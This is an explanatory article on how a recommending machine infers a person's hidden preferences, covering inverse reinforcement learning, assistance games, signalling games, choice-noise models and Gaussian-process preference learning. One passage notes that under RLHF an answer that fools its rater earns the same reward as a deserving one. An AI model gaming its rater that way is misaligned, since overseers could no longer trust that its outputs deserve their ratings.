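# Inferring a principal's hidden utility from their signals when a robot recommends actions

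## The problem of acting on preferences only the principal knows

Machines that act for people often have to recommend something without knowing what the person wants. Researchers model the machine as forming a belief about the person's preferences from what the person does or says, then picking the action that looks best under that belief. The person is called the principal, and anything the principal does or says that carries evidence about those preferences is a signal. In this literature, "robot" means any such machine, including a recipe app.

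*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) uses an example close to a recipe app. A cook wants to make a very good risotto and varies only the amount of butter, from 1 to 9 units. The robot cannot observe how her enjoyment changes with the butter. It gets only a handful of comparisons: she prefers 6.5 units to 3.5, 7 to 5, 3.5 to 8.5, and so on. She already has a best recipe of her own, and the robot must decide whether to propose a new one.

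### Utility, belief and strategy

The curve in the cook's head is her utility, a function that gives each option a number, higher for options she likes better. Papers write $\nu$ for the whole function, or $\theta$ where the unknown part comes down to a parameter. The robot's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible utilities before any signal arrives, and its posterior is the set it assigns afterwards. Bayes' rule takes it from one to the other:

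$$P(\theta \mid \text{signal}) = \frac{P(\text{signal} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\text{signal} \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

Suppose there are only two kinds of cook, one who prefers rich food and one who prefers light food, and the robot initially considers them equally likely. A new recipe has more butter than the cook's usual dish, which makes it worth 2 more to a cook who prefers rich food and 4 less to one who prefers light food. The expected change in value is −1, so the robot should not recommend the new recipe. Now the cook picks the richer of two sample dishes. If a cook who prefers rich food would do that 90% of the time and one who prefers light food 30% of the time, the posterior probability that she prefers rich food is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. The expected change rises to +0.5, so the robot should now recommend the new recipe.

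But suppose light-taste cooks would pick the richer sample 60% of the time, perhaps because they often cook for guests. Then the posterior is 0.45/0.75, or 0.6, the expected change is −0.4, and the robot should not make the recommendation. The result differs for the same cook and the same choice because the robot has a different human model, its assumption about how likely each signal is under each possible utility.

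A strategy, or policy, specifies what a player will do in every situation they might face. The human's strategy maps her utility to signals, and the robot's maps signals to actions. So the term $P(\text{signal} \mid \theta)$ in Bayes' rule is the robot's guess at the human's strategy. A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a fixed strategy of the other player.

### Inverse reinforcement learning and its two flaws

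Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) was already a standard tool for recovering hidden preferences from behaviour before anyone framed assistance as a game between human and robot. Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that maximises a given reward function, which plays the same role as a utility. IRL instead infers the reward function from behaviour. Its literature goes back to Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, stated the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. There are always many, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal. Some early algorithms used a further rule to select one candidate, while Bayesian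 versions spread probability over the candidates.

The obvious way to build an assistant with IRL is to have it watch the person, infer their reward, and act on it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in this approach and illustrates both with examples involving coffee.

People's behaviour in the morning shows that they want coffee. A robot that adopted the inferred reward as its own would try to get coffee for itself, which wouldn't help anyone. The designer can easily fix this by giving the robot one fixed objective, to maximise reward for the human, so that learning changes only the robot's estimate of what that reward is.

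The other, deeper flaw is that IRL assumes the person performs the task efficiently, as if no robot were there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this assumption demonstration by expert. But a robot learns little from watching someone make her coffee efficiently. To teach it well, she would also explain the steps, show it where the spare coffee is, and cover what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does. None of this is efficient coffee-making, so it doesn't fit the standard IRL assumption. An algorithm that relies on the assumption could even treat a detour to the spare-coffee cupboard as evidence that the person values the detour.

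Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) write in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that once the robot's actions affect the human's outcomes, she may choose an action partly for what it will lead the robot to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that speed up the robot's learning, even if this loses some reward. This is a prediction about what would benefit such users, and whether they actually teach this way is an empirical question.

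### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore built a model with two players, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Most later papers call it an assistance game. It consists of:

- a set $S$ of states of the world;
- a set $A^H$ of actions for the human and a set $A^R$ for the robot;
- a rule $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ that gives the probability of each next state;
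- a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters, and a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ that pays both players the same amount;
- a prior $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ over the first state and the parameter, which both players know;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

Play begins with a chance draw of $s_0$ and $\theta$ from the prior. The human sees $\theta$ and the robot does not. At each step both see the state, both act, and each observes the other's action. In the 2016 version they choose at the same moment. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the human move first, so that the robot can respond to her action within the same step. A pair of strategies then has one score, the expected sum of discounted rewards:

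$$J(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big]$$

The parameter $\theta$ can stand for almost anything. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, suggest that in a coding task it could be the set of tests a program should pass. In their experiments, set in a world modelled on the game Minecraft, $\theta$ is the plan of a house that the human has in mind and the assistant helps to build. They propose assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. In RLHF the human is an outside source of ratings, so an answer that fools the rater gets the same reward as one that deserves its rating. In an assistance game the human is a player, and the robot's payoff depends on the true $\theta$ rather than on the human's opinion of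 its work.

The design follows three principles of Russell's. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) takes the same principles as its starting point. The robot's only objective is to realise human preferences, so it shares the human's reward. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are, so $\theta$ is hidden from it. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them, so the robot learns from $a^H$.

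The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, because both players earn more when the robot knows more. The designer doesn't have to write "teach" or "learn" into the objective. But a shared reward cannot make the players understand each other. The best possible score $J$ is what they could reach if they agreed on their strategies before the human saw $\theta$, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state explicitly that a real robot would still face a coordination problem.

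The common prior is also a strong assumption. It lets the human work out what the robot will believe after each of her actions, which she must know to choose her signals well. Benavoli and colleagues make the same assumption in their off-switch paper and concede that it is unlikely to hold in real applications.

### One round as a signalling game

Game theorists had long studied a simpler situation with the same shape. In a signalling game an informed sender chooses a message and an uninformed receiver then acts. Play runs as follows:

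1. Nature draws the sender's type $t$ from a probability distribution $p(t)$.
2. The sender sees $t$ and chooses a message $m$.
3. The receiver sees $m$, but not $t$, and chooses an action $a$.
4. The sender receives $u_S(t, m, a)$ and the receiver $u_R(t, m, a)$.

The receiver's belief after any message the sender's strategy can produce must follow from that strategy by Bayes' rule. The players are in equilibrium when each player's strategy is also a best response to the other's, and one game can have several quite different kinds of equilibria. Benavoli and colleagues let the sender move again after certain actions of the receiver, which lets them model a robot that proposes something and waits for permission.

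An assistance game that stops after one round has the structure of a signalling game. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses this one-round game as its building block. The human sees $\theta$ and acts, the robot sees only her action and acts in turn, and both receive $r(a_H, a_A; \theta)$. The type is $\theta$, the message is the human's action, and the receiver is the robot. The human's strategy maps $\Theta$ to her actions, and the robot's strategy maps her actions to its own. In a general signalling game $u_S$ and $u_R$ can differ arbitrarily, but here they are the same function, so the players have common interests.

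The reward also depends on the message itself. Telling the app "I like butter" doesn't change dinner, and game theorists call a message that doesn't itself affect anyone's payoff cheap talk. Putting butter in the pan changes tonight's dinner as well as telling the robot something. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues treat the tension between informative and rewarding actions as central to the problem, and a small game from the 2016 paper shows how large that tension is.

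In that game, the human makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. The robot initially considers every value in that range equally likely.

If $\theta$ is 0.49, the human slightly prefers staples. Acting alone, she would make two staples and earn 1.02, rather than one paperclip and one staple for 1.00. A robot that expects people to act as if alone infers from two staples that $\theta$ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. At the true $\theta$, those are worth 45.9. If she had made one of each, the same robot would have inferred indifference and made 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

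The action with the highest reward on its own is therefore the wrong signal to send. Choosing one of each is slightly misleading, since she is not exactly indifferent, but it serves her because it leads the robot to the right action.

### Where the idea came from

The philosopher David Lewis introduced signalling games in his 1969 book *Convention* to explain how signals can acquire meaning without prior agreement in words. In one of his examples, lanterns warned how the redcoats were coming. Two lanterns meant "by sea" only because the sender hung two when the redcoats came by sea and the receivers acted accordingly. In Lewis's games, both players want the receiver to take the action that fits the true state.

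His simplest case, with two states, two signals and two actions, shows why common interests are not enough. Each player has four deterministic strategies, which makes sixteen pairs. If the states are equally likely, two of those pairs always produce the right action, two always produce the wrong one, and the other twelve are right half the time. Nothing in the players' interests favours one of the two perfect pairs over the other, so a robot that fully shares its principal's goal will still always choose the wrong action if it has settled on the opposite code from hers.

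Economists applied signalling games to conflicts of interest. In Michael Spence's 1973 model, job applicants acquire education to convince employers that they have high ability, and applicants with low ability want to convince employers of the same thing. The word "principal" comes from another branch of economics, the principal–agent problem, in which an employer designs incentives so that an employee serves the employer's profit. The incentives are needed because employees have desires of their own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that in artificial intelligence the misalignment comes entirely from missing information, because anyone who could write down the correct reward function could program it into the machine.

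*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) compares AI alignment to the principal-agent problem and treats CIRL, with one human and one robot, as the base case of assistance games. Its examples include students whom universities reward for grades while society hopes they gain knowledge, and recommendation systems that pursue engagement and end up promoting polarising or addictive content. A recommendation system can do harm without desires of its own if it is good at pursuing a badly specified objective. The assistance game removes the conflict of interest by assuming that the robot maximises the human's reward, without examining whether a given training method produces such a robot.

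The closest earlier work is on software assistants. In 2007, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues proposed in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* that an assistant should treat the user's goal as the hidden part of the world's state. Fern and Tadepalli called the resulting model a hidden-goal Markov decision process in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (2010). (A Markov decision process models acting over time, where the next state depends only on the present state and the action.) The fullest account is the 2014 journal version by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, also titled *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. In it, the user picks a goal from a finite set, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open. The user and assistant take turns, and the assistant sees every action but never the goal. It can help, for instance by offering a shortcut to the folder it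 expects the user to want, or do nothing.

Unlike an assistance game, the model of Fern and colleagues treats the user's strategy as fixed, represented as a table of how likely each action is in each state under each goal. The user may be clumsy, and the strategy "need not be optimal in any sense", but it does not change in response to the assistant, so the user never teaches on purpose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a player to capture the incentive to teach. This makes the problem harder, because there are now two strategies to find, and it requires the stronger assumption that the human can anticipate the robot.

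The older approach is still in use. Laidlaw and colleagues present their work as a way of solving assistance games, but they first fix a human strategy, learned by imitation, and then search for the robot's best response to it. This is essentially the problem Fern and colleagues posed, and it has the same weakness. As Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge, an assistant that misunderstands how people communicate may do poorly with real people.

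## Turning a signal into a belief about utility

In the example of the two kinds of cook, the likelihoods of 90% and 30% were given. A robot usually has to calculate them, often for signals that nobody has tabulated, such as a push on its arm. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed a single method for this, in which the robot treats whatever the person did as a choice from a set of options and assumes that she tends to choose options with higher reward.

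### Signals as choices from a set

The option set $\mathcal{C}$ contains everything the person could have done instead. A grounding function $\psi$ turns each option into robot behaviour. The robot needs it because a reward function scores what happens in the world, and a push or a button press has no score of its own. The probability that the person chooses option $c$ is then

$$P(c \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, R_\theta(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, R_\theta(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

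The principal is more likely, but not certain, to choose a better option, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly reward affects the choice. Bayes' rule then combines this likelihood with the prior to give the posterior. The formula scores an option only by its reward, so it does not describe a principal who picks a signal because of what the robot will infer from it.

Jeon and colleagues fitted many kinds of signal into this form, among them the following:

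| Signal | Options the person had | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | the two behaviours shown | that behaviour |
| Demonstration | every path she could have shown | that path |
| Push on the arm | every push she could have given | the planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new point |
| Off switch | press it, or do nothing | stopping on the spot, or finishing the plan |
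| Praise or scolding | either one | what the robot did, or what she had expected it to do |

What a robot can infer from a person's choice depends as much on the options she rejected as on the one she took. In a small grid world, the robot had to learn how much a person cared about reaching a goal, staying off a rug and keeping the rug clean. When she chose between two paths that both ended at the goal, the robot learned nothing about how much she cared about reaching it. It did learn about this from a demonstration, because she could have shown a path that ended somewhere else.

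Doing nothing is one of the options in the off-switch row, so silence is evidence too. Suppose the robot is about to stir more butter into the risotto, and the cook can stop it or let it continue by saying nothing. Letting it continue is worth 1 more to her than stopping it if she prefers rich food, and 2 less if she prefers light food. With $\beta = 1$, she stays silent with probability $e^1/(e^1 + e^0) = 0.73$ if she prefers rich food and 0.12 if she prefers light food. If the robot initially considered the two preferences equally likely, her silence raises the probability of a preference for rich food from 0.5 to 0.86.

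All of this assumes that she was watching. If she had left the kitchen, silence was her only option under either utility, so the probability should stay at 0.5. A robot that assigns a 50% chance to her having been out of the room ends up at 0.61. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the designer may get an implicit option set wrong, because nobody observes it, and that the robot will then learn the wrong reward.

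The same reasoning applies to signals the person left before the robot arrived. An untrodden carpet beside a worn path suggests that people avoided the carpet on purpose. If several signals are independent given the utility, the robot multiplies their likelihoods. It can use a separate $\beta$ for each kind of signal.

### Three models of a comparison

Comparisons have the simplest option set and the longest history of theory. Let $\Delta = \nu(z) - \nu(y)$ be the amount by which option $z$ is better for the principal than option $y$. The simplest human model is errorless choice, in which she always picks the better one:

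$$P(z \text{ over } y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Delta > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \Delta < 0 \end{cases}$$

People under time pressure, or faced with two options they can barely tell apart, do not choose like that. A second model adds Gaussian noise. She judges each option with an independent error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and picks whichever seems better at that moment. The difference between two such errors has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\sigma$, so

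$$P(z \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. Statisticians call this the probit model. Benavoli and colleagues write it this way in their December 2025 paper. Their February version divides by $\sigma$ alone, so a gap of 1 with $\sigma = 1$ gives 0.84 there and 0.76 in December, and a value of $\sigma$ from one paper cannot go straight into the other's formula.

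The third model, Boltzmann choice, is the general formula above with only two options:

$$P(z \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

When the Boltzmann formula is applied to pairs, researchers usually call it the Bradley–Terry model. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes this model as the de facto standard for learning utilities from comparisons, and it is the usual choice in RLHF. It can be derived by assuming that the errors in people's judgments follow a Gumbel distribution instead of a normal one. Jeon and colleagues justify the Boltzmann formula differently. If the robot knows only that a person's choices come, on average, within some fixed distance of the best reward, the formula gives the distribution that assumes the least beyond that.

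With $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, the probability of choosing the better option is:

| Utility gap | Errorless | Gaussian noise | Boltzmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.760 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.921 | 0.881 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.982 |

The two noisy models give similar error rates at small gaps, but at a gap of 4 the chance of a mistake is about 0.2% under Gaussian noise and 1.8% under Boltzmann choice. So if she picks an option that some candidate utility rates 4 points worse, a robot that assumes Gaussian noise reduces its belief in that candidate far more sharply than one that assumes Boltzmann choice. Her choices approach errorless as $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero in the Gaussian model or as $\beta$ grows without limit in the Boltzmann model. At $\beta = 0$, she picks either option with equal probability.

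The formulas can also produce likelihoods like those of the two cooks. Under Boltzmann choice with $\beta = 1$, a cook has a 90% chance of picking the richer sample if its utility to them is 2.2 higher than the other sample's, and a 30% chance if it is 0.85 lower.

### Learning a curve from eight comparisons

A real cook's utility for butter is a curve that varies with the amount, though assuming only two types of cook makes the arithmetic easier. In the risotto example of Benavoli and colleagues, the cook compares eight pairs of butter amounts and prefers 6.5 to 3.5, 7 to 5, 6.5 to 5.5, 3.5 to 8.5, 1 to 9, 7 to 1.5, 4.5 to 7.5, and 3.5 to 4.

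The robot can deduce very little from this list by logic alone. The list mentions twelve different amounts, which form 66 pairs. It settles eight pairs directly, and two more follow by transitivity, since 6.5 is better than 3.5, which is better than both 8.5 and 4. The other 56 remain open, including 6.5 against 7, the two amounts that look most promising. Because 4 is worse than both 3.5 and 6.5, her utility dips between those two, so a robot that assumed a single ideal amount of butter could not fit the data.

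To fill the gaps, the robot needs a prior over curves. Benavoli and colleagues use a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole functions. For any finite list of amounts, it treats the utilities at those amounts as jointly normal. A mean function, usually zero everywhere, gives their averages, and a kernel $k(x, x')$ gives the covariance between the utilities at two amounts. A common kernel, here with its variance set to 1, is

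$$k(x, x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x - x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The length-scale $\ell$ controls how quickly the curve can change. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) sets it to 1.5 in a similar example about room temperature. With that value, the correlation between the utilities of 6.5 and 7 units of butter is 0.95, but it is only 0.14 between those of 6.5 and 3.5 units. The prior thus assumes that similar recipes taste similar, and little else about the curve.

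This is enough for one comparison to change the robot's beliefs about other amounts. Before any data, the robot gives 7 units an even chance of being better than 3.5. After it learns that 6.5 beats 3.5, that probability rises to 0.92. The probability that 9 units beats 3.5 also rises, to 0.70, mostly because losing the comparison lowered the robot's estimate of 3.5. The later comparison, in which 3.5 beats 8.5, lowers the probability for 9 units again.

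Under errorless choice, the likelihood of all eight comparisons is a product of ones and zeros:

$$p(\mathcal{D} \mid \nu) = I[\nu(6.5) > \nu(3.5)] \cdot I[\nu(7) > \nu(5)] \cdots I[\nu(3.5) > \nu(4)]$$

Each factor $I$ equals 1 if its inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so Bayes' rule deletes every curve that breaks any inequality and keeps the rest in proportion to their prior probability. Deleting curves makes the distribution lopsided, so it is no longer a Gaussian process. Benavoli and colleagues replace it with the nearest Gaussian one to simplify the algebra. Benavoli and Azzimonti warn that such symmetric approximations are inaccurate, and they draw samples from the lopsided distribution instead.

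After thirty comparisons, the average of the robot's remaining curves ranks the amounts in the same order as the cook does, though its heights still differ from those of her own curve. Further comparisons can also settle the order of two options that the person never compared directly. In the temperature example, after 19 comparisons, none involving 18 degrees, the model did not show clearly whether the person preferred 18 or 20. After 40 comparisons, none of them between 18 and 20, the model gave a probability close to 1 that she preferred 20.

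However, if we assume the cook never makes errors, Bayes' rule divides by zero when the cook picks 6.5 over 3.5 today and 3.5 over 6.5 tomorrow, because no curve fits both answers. Replacing each $I$ with $\Phi\big((\nu(z)-\nu(y))/\sqrt{2}\sigma\big)$ solves this, since a curve that disagrees with an answer then becomes less probable, but its probability stays above zero.

The replacement multiplies the factors together, which assumes that she makes a new error in every comparison. If the error comes from the option itself, for example because the 3.5-unit sample was burnt, it affects every comparison that includes that sample. Benavoli and Azzimonti tested this with 80 simulated comparisons in which each temperature had one fixed error. The model that assumed new errors fitted the noise as if it were taste and understated the uncertainty in the result.

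### What errorless comparisons leave open

More comparisons would not remove the mismatch in heights that remains after thirty. Replacing $\nu$ with $g(\nu)$, for any strictly increasing function $g$, preserves the ranking of the options, so an errorless chooser gives exactly the same answers. Even a complete set of comparisons therefore determines the utility only up to such a change. The robot can learn that the principal prefers A to B and B to C, but not whether the first gap in utility is a hundred times the second.

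This does no harm if the robot only has to pick the best of several certain outcomes, but it does when actions are risky. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows this with a minimal example. A safe action yields 0, while a risky one yields some positive amount $r_{win}$ half the time and −10 the other half. Errorless comparisons reveal that the principal prefers winning to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to losing, whatever the value of $r_{win}$. But the risky action is better only if $r_{win}$ is above 10, which comparisons between these outcomes can't determine.

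A recommender can rarely avoid this problem, because its uncertainty about the principal's utility turns even a perfectly predictable dish into a gamble. With a possible gain of 2 and a possible loss of 4 at even odds, the buttery recipe had an expected change of −1 and was not worth recommending. Had the possible loss been 1, the expected change would have been +0.5 and the robot should have recommended it. Errorless choices would be identical in both cases, so the sizes of the gains and losses that a Gaussian-process robot weighs come from its prior. Benavoli and Azzimonti fix the kernel's variance at 1 in the errorless model because the data cannot determine it.

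The robot can learn about the gaps between her utilities by offering her gambles. Her choice between her usual dish and a coin toss between a superb dish and a burnt one depends on how much she prefers the superb dish to the usual one, and the usual one to the burnt one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that a full set of consistent preferences over gambles determines the utility except for its zero point and unit, which don't affect which action has the highest expected utility. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) applies this result to reward learning.

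### What an assumed noise level adds

The other solution is to learn from the principal's mistakes, which can reveal more than error-free choices would. If she chooses $z$ over $y$ in 76 of 100 repeated trials, a robot that assumes Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 1$ can use the table in reverse to infer a utility gap of 1. Skalse and colleagues prove the general version for Boltzmann choice. With unlimited data, noisy comparisons determine the reward more precisely than noiseless ones, because the frequency of mistakes depends on the size of the gap. They add that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise.

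The assumed noise model can change whether the robot should make a recommendation. Suppose a new recipe comes out well 18% of the time and badly otherwise. In repeated tests, the cook prefers the good version to her usual dish in 99.8% of choices, and her usual dish to the bad version in 76%. Under Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 1$, the gain is 4.07 and the loss 1.00, so the expected change is $0.18 \times 4.07 - 0.82 \times 1.00 = -0.09$ and the robot should not recommend the recipe. Under Boltzmann choice with $\beta = 1$, the same percentages give a gain of 6.21 and a loss of 1.15, so the expected change is +0.17 and the robot should recommend it. Changing $\sigma$ or $\beta$ scales the gain and loss by the same factor, so neither result changes sign. The disagreement comes from the shape of the noise, and the cook has given no evidence about it.

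Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, point out that without any assumption about the distribution of the noise, choices reveal nothing about preferences, not even their direction. Suppose a cook values a rich dish 0.8 more than the alternative on four evenings out of five, and 4.2 less on the fifth. She chooses it 80% of the time, yet on average it is worth 0.2 less to her than the alternative. Both noisy models assume symmetric errors, so both would imply that she prefers the rich dish.

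Real data sets fit the assumption even less well. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, observe that preference data for language models usually contain a single comparison for each pair of answers, so there is no choice frequency from which to infer the size of a utility gap. The model has to infer it by generalising across different pairs. Their best argument is that even if frequencies were available, they could reflect how easy a difference is to see instead of how much it matters. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so the Boltzmann formula assigns both improvements the same size.

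Their experiment is less decisive. They asked five labellers how much they would pay to swap one answer for another, and collected over 25,000 such judgements. A model trained on the stated amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on plain comparisons. But the first model was trained on the same kind of number it was tested on. The amounts were also hypothetical, since the labellers paid nothing.

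The robot can infer only the ratio of a utility gap to the noise level $\sigma$, because a gap of 1 with $\sigma = 1$ and a gap of 2 with $\sigma = 2$ produce identical choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the same point about $\beta$, which the standard model sets to 1. This ambiguity is harmless when one person answers one kind of question, because the unit of utility is arbitrary, but it matters when the robot combines signals of unequal reliability. For example, demonstrating a task may be much harder than comparing two attempts at it, in which case a robot that uses the same $\beta$ for both will give the demonstrations too much weight.

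Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, therefore measured $\beta$ first. They gave people a known reward to pursue, recorded their feedback, and chose the $\beta$ that fitted it best. They also proved that assuming a higher $\beta$ makes the robot more confident, regardless of how reliable the person actually is. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets $\beta$ vary from one answer to the next, according to how reliable each is likely to be.

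Response times offer evidence about the size of a gap that doesn't depend on a formula for mistakes, since people tend to decide faster when the difference is large. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues turn this into a test. If she chooses $z$ with probability $p$ above one half, and at every time $t$

$$F_y(t) \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,F_z(t)$$

where $F_z(t)$ and $F_y(t)$ are the shares of her choices of each option made by time $t$, then $z$ is at least as good for her as $y$, whatever the shape of the noise. The cook with one bad evening in five would fail the test, because her rare refusals of the rich dish would be her quickest decisions, and the robot would rightly draw no conclusion.

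Response speed also varies with the person and the length of the text, so Kaufmann and colleagues rank response times only within similar groups, such as the answers of one annotator. In their synthetic tests, this method performed as well as the standard Bradley–Terry method while using 61–83% as much data. But the response times in those tests were simulated using the same link between speed and strength of preference that the method relies on.

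## How the assumed human strategy changes belief and recommendation

The game with paperclips and staples is small enough that we can work out exactly how the human model affects the robot's belief and, through it, the recommendation. As before, the human makes two items and the robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ uniform between 0 and 1.

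Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give these rules, the case $\theta = 0.49$ and the range of $\theta$ in which a teaching human makes one of each. In a separate work, Hadfield-Menell also gives the three totals the human chooses between. The other figures for this game are calculated directly from its rules and appear in neither work.

### Acting on the average

The robot moves last and gets no further signals, so it should pick whatever has the highest expected payoff under its posterior. Ninety paperclips pay $90\theta$, which is linear in $\theta$, so their expected payoff depends only on the posterior mean. If $m$ is that mean, the robot compares

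$$90m \ \text{(paperclips)}, \qquad 50 \ \text{(50 of each)}, \qquad 90(1-m) \ \text{(staples)}.$$

Staples are best when $m$, the mean of the robot's belief about $\theta$, is below 4/9, and paperclips are best when it is above 5/9. In between, the robot should make 50 of each. Before any signal, $m$ is 1/2, so a human model has to move it by at least 1/18 to change the recommendation. The spread of the belief doesn't matter, so a robot that is certain $\theta$ is 0.5 and one that has no idea what $\theta$ is should both make 50 of each.

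Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the general rule as their Theorem 2. Once the human has finished demonstrating and the robot acts alone, the robot's optimal policy is the one that maximises reward for the mean $\theta$ of its belief. The proof comes from Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Fix any policy $\pi$ in a world with finitely many states, and let the vector $R$ list the reward of each state. The value of following $\pi$ from each state is then

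$$V^\pi(R) = (I - \gamma T^\pi)^{-1} R,$$

where $T^\pi$ holds the probabilities of moving from state to state under $\pi$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The matrix doesn't depend on $R$, so taking the expectation over the robot's belief gives

$$\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(R)] = (I - \gamma T^\pi)^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}[R].$$

The right-hand side is the value $\pi$ would have if the mean reward were the true reward. Since the equation holds for every policy, the best policy for the mean reward is also the best in expectation.

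The rule requires that the reward be linear in $\theta$, as it is here, and that the robot have nothing left to learn. If the reward is not linear, the robot has to average the reward functions themselves, because the reward at the mean $\theta$ can differ from the mean reward. A robot that could still ask the human a question might do better by asking first.

The robot can go wrong if it acts on the single most probable $\theta$ instead. Ramachandran and Amir advise against this when the posterior has several peaks, but in this game it can fail even when there is only one. If the human is noisy and the robot sees two staples, the most probable value of $\theta$ is 0 for every positive rationality coefficient $\beta$. Even with $\beta = 0.01$, when her choices are almost random, a robot acting on that value would make 90 staples.

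### What two staples can mean

Suppose the robot sees two staples. If it expects an expert, who maximises only the reward from her own turn, its posterior mean is 1/4, as before. Making 90 staples then has an expected payoff of 67.5, compared with 50 for making 50 of each.

A teaching human makes two staples less often, only when $\theta$ is below 41/92, or about 0.446. When $\theta$ is between that value and 1/2, she makes one of each, for reasons the next calculation shows. The posterior mean after she makes two staples therefore falls to 41/184, or 0.223. The robot is now more confident that she prefers staples, but it would have made 90 staples in either case.

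For a noisy human, the Boltzmann formula gives

$$P(\text{two staples} \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{2\beta(1-\theta)}}{e^{2\beta(1-\theta)} + e^{\beta} + e^{2\beta\theta}}.$$

With a uniform prior, the posterior mean is the average of $\theta$ weighted by this probability. It is roughly $1/2 - \beta/6$ when $\beta$ is small, and it falls to the cut-off of 4/9 when $\beta$ is about 0.34.

| Human model | Mean of $\theta$ after two staples | Expected payoff of 90 staples | Robot makes |
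|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.250 | 67.5 | 90 staples |
| Teaching human | 0.223 | 69.9 | 90 staples |
| Noisy, $\beta = 5$ | 0.240 | 68.4 | 90 staples |
| Noisy, $\beta = 1$ | 0.355 | 58.1 | 90 staples |
| Noisy, $\beta = 0.2$ | 0.467 | 48.0 | 50 of each |

A human with $\beta = 0.34$ is very unreliable. Even if she valued only staples, she would make two staples 45% of the time, one of each 32% and two paperclips 23%. If the robot assumes she is any noisier than that, it makes 50 staples and 50 paperclips whatever she makes.

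In the $\beta = 5$ row, the signal is slightly stronger evidence for staples than it was from an expert, even though the human's choices are noisier. This happens because she has a third option. When $\theta$ is close to 1/2, all three actions have about the same utility and a noisy human picks among them nearly at random, so fewer of her "two staples" signals come from that region.

Ghosal and colleagues concluded that assuming a low $\beta$ is the risk-averse choice, and still a good one when the person is optimal. They reasoned that a high $\beta$ makes the robot overfit to mistakes. For example, if $\theta$ is 0.9 and the human makes two staples by accident, a robot that assumes $\beta = 1$ gives that action a probability of 12% under the true $\theta$. A robot that assumes $\beta = 5$ gives it 0.03%, so it nearly rules out the true $\theta$.

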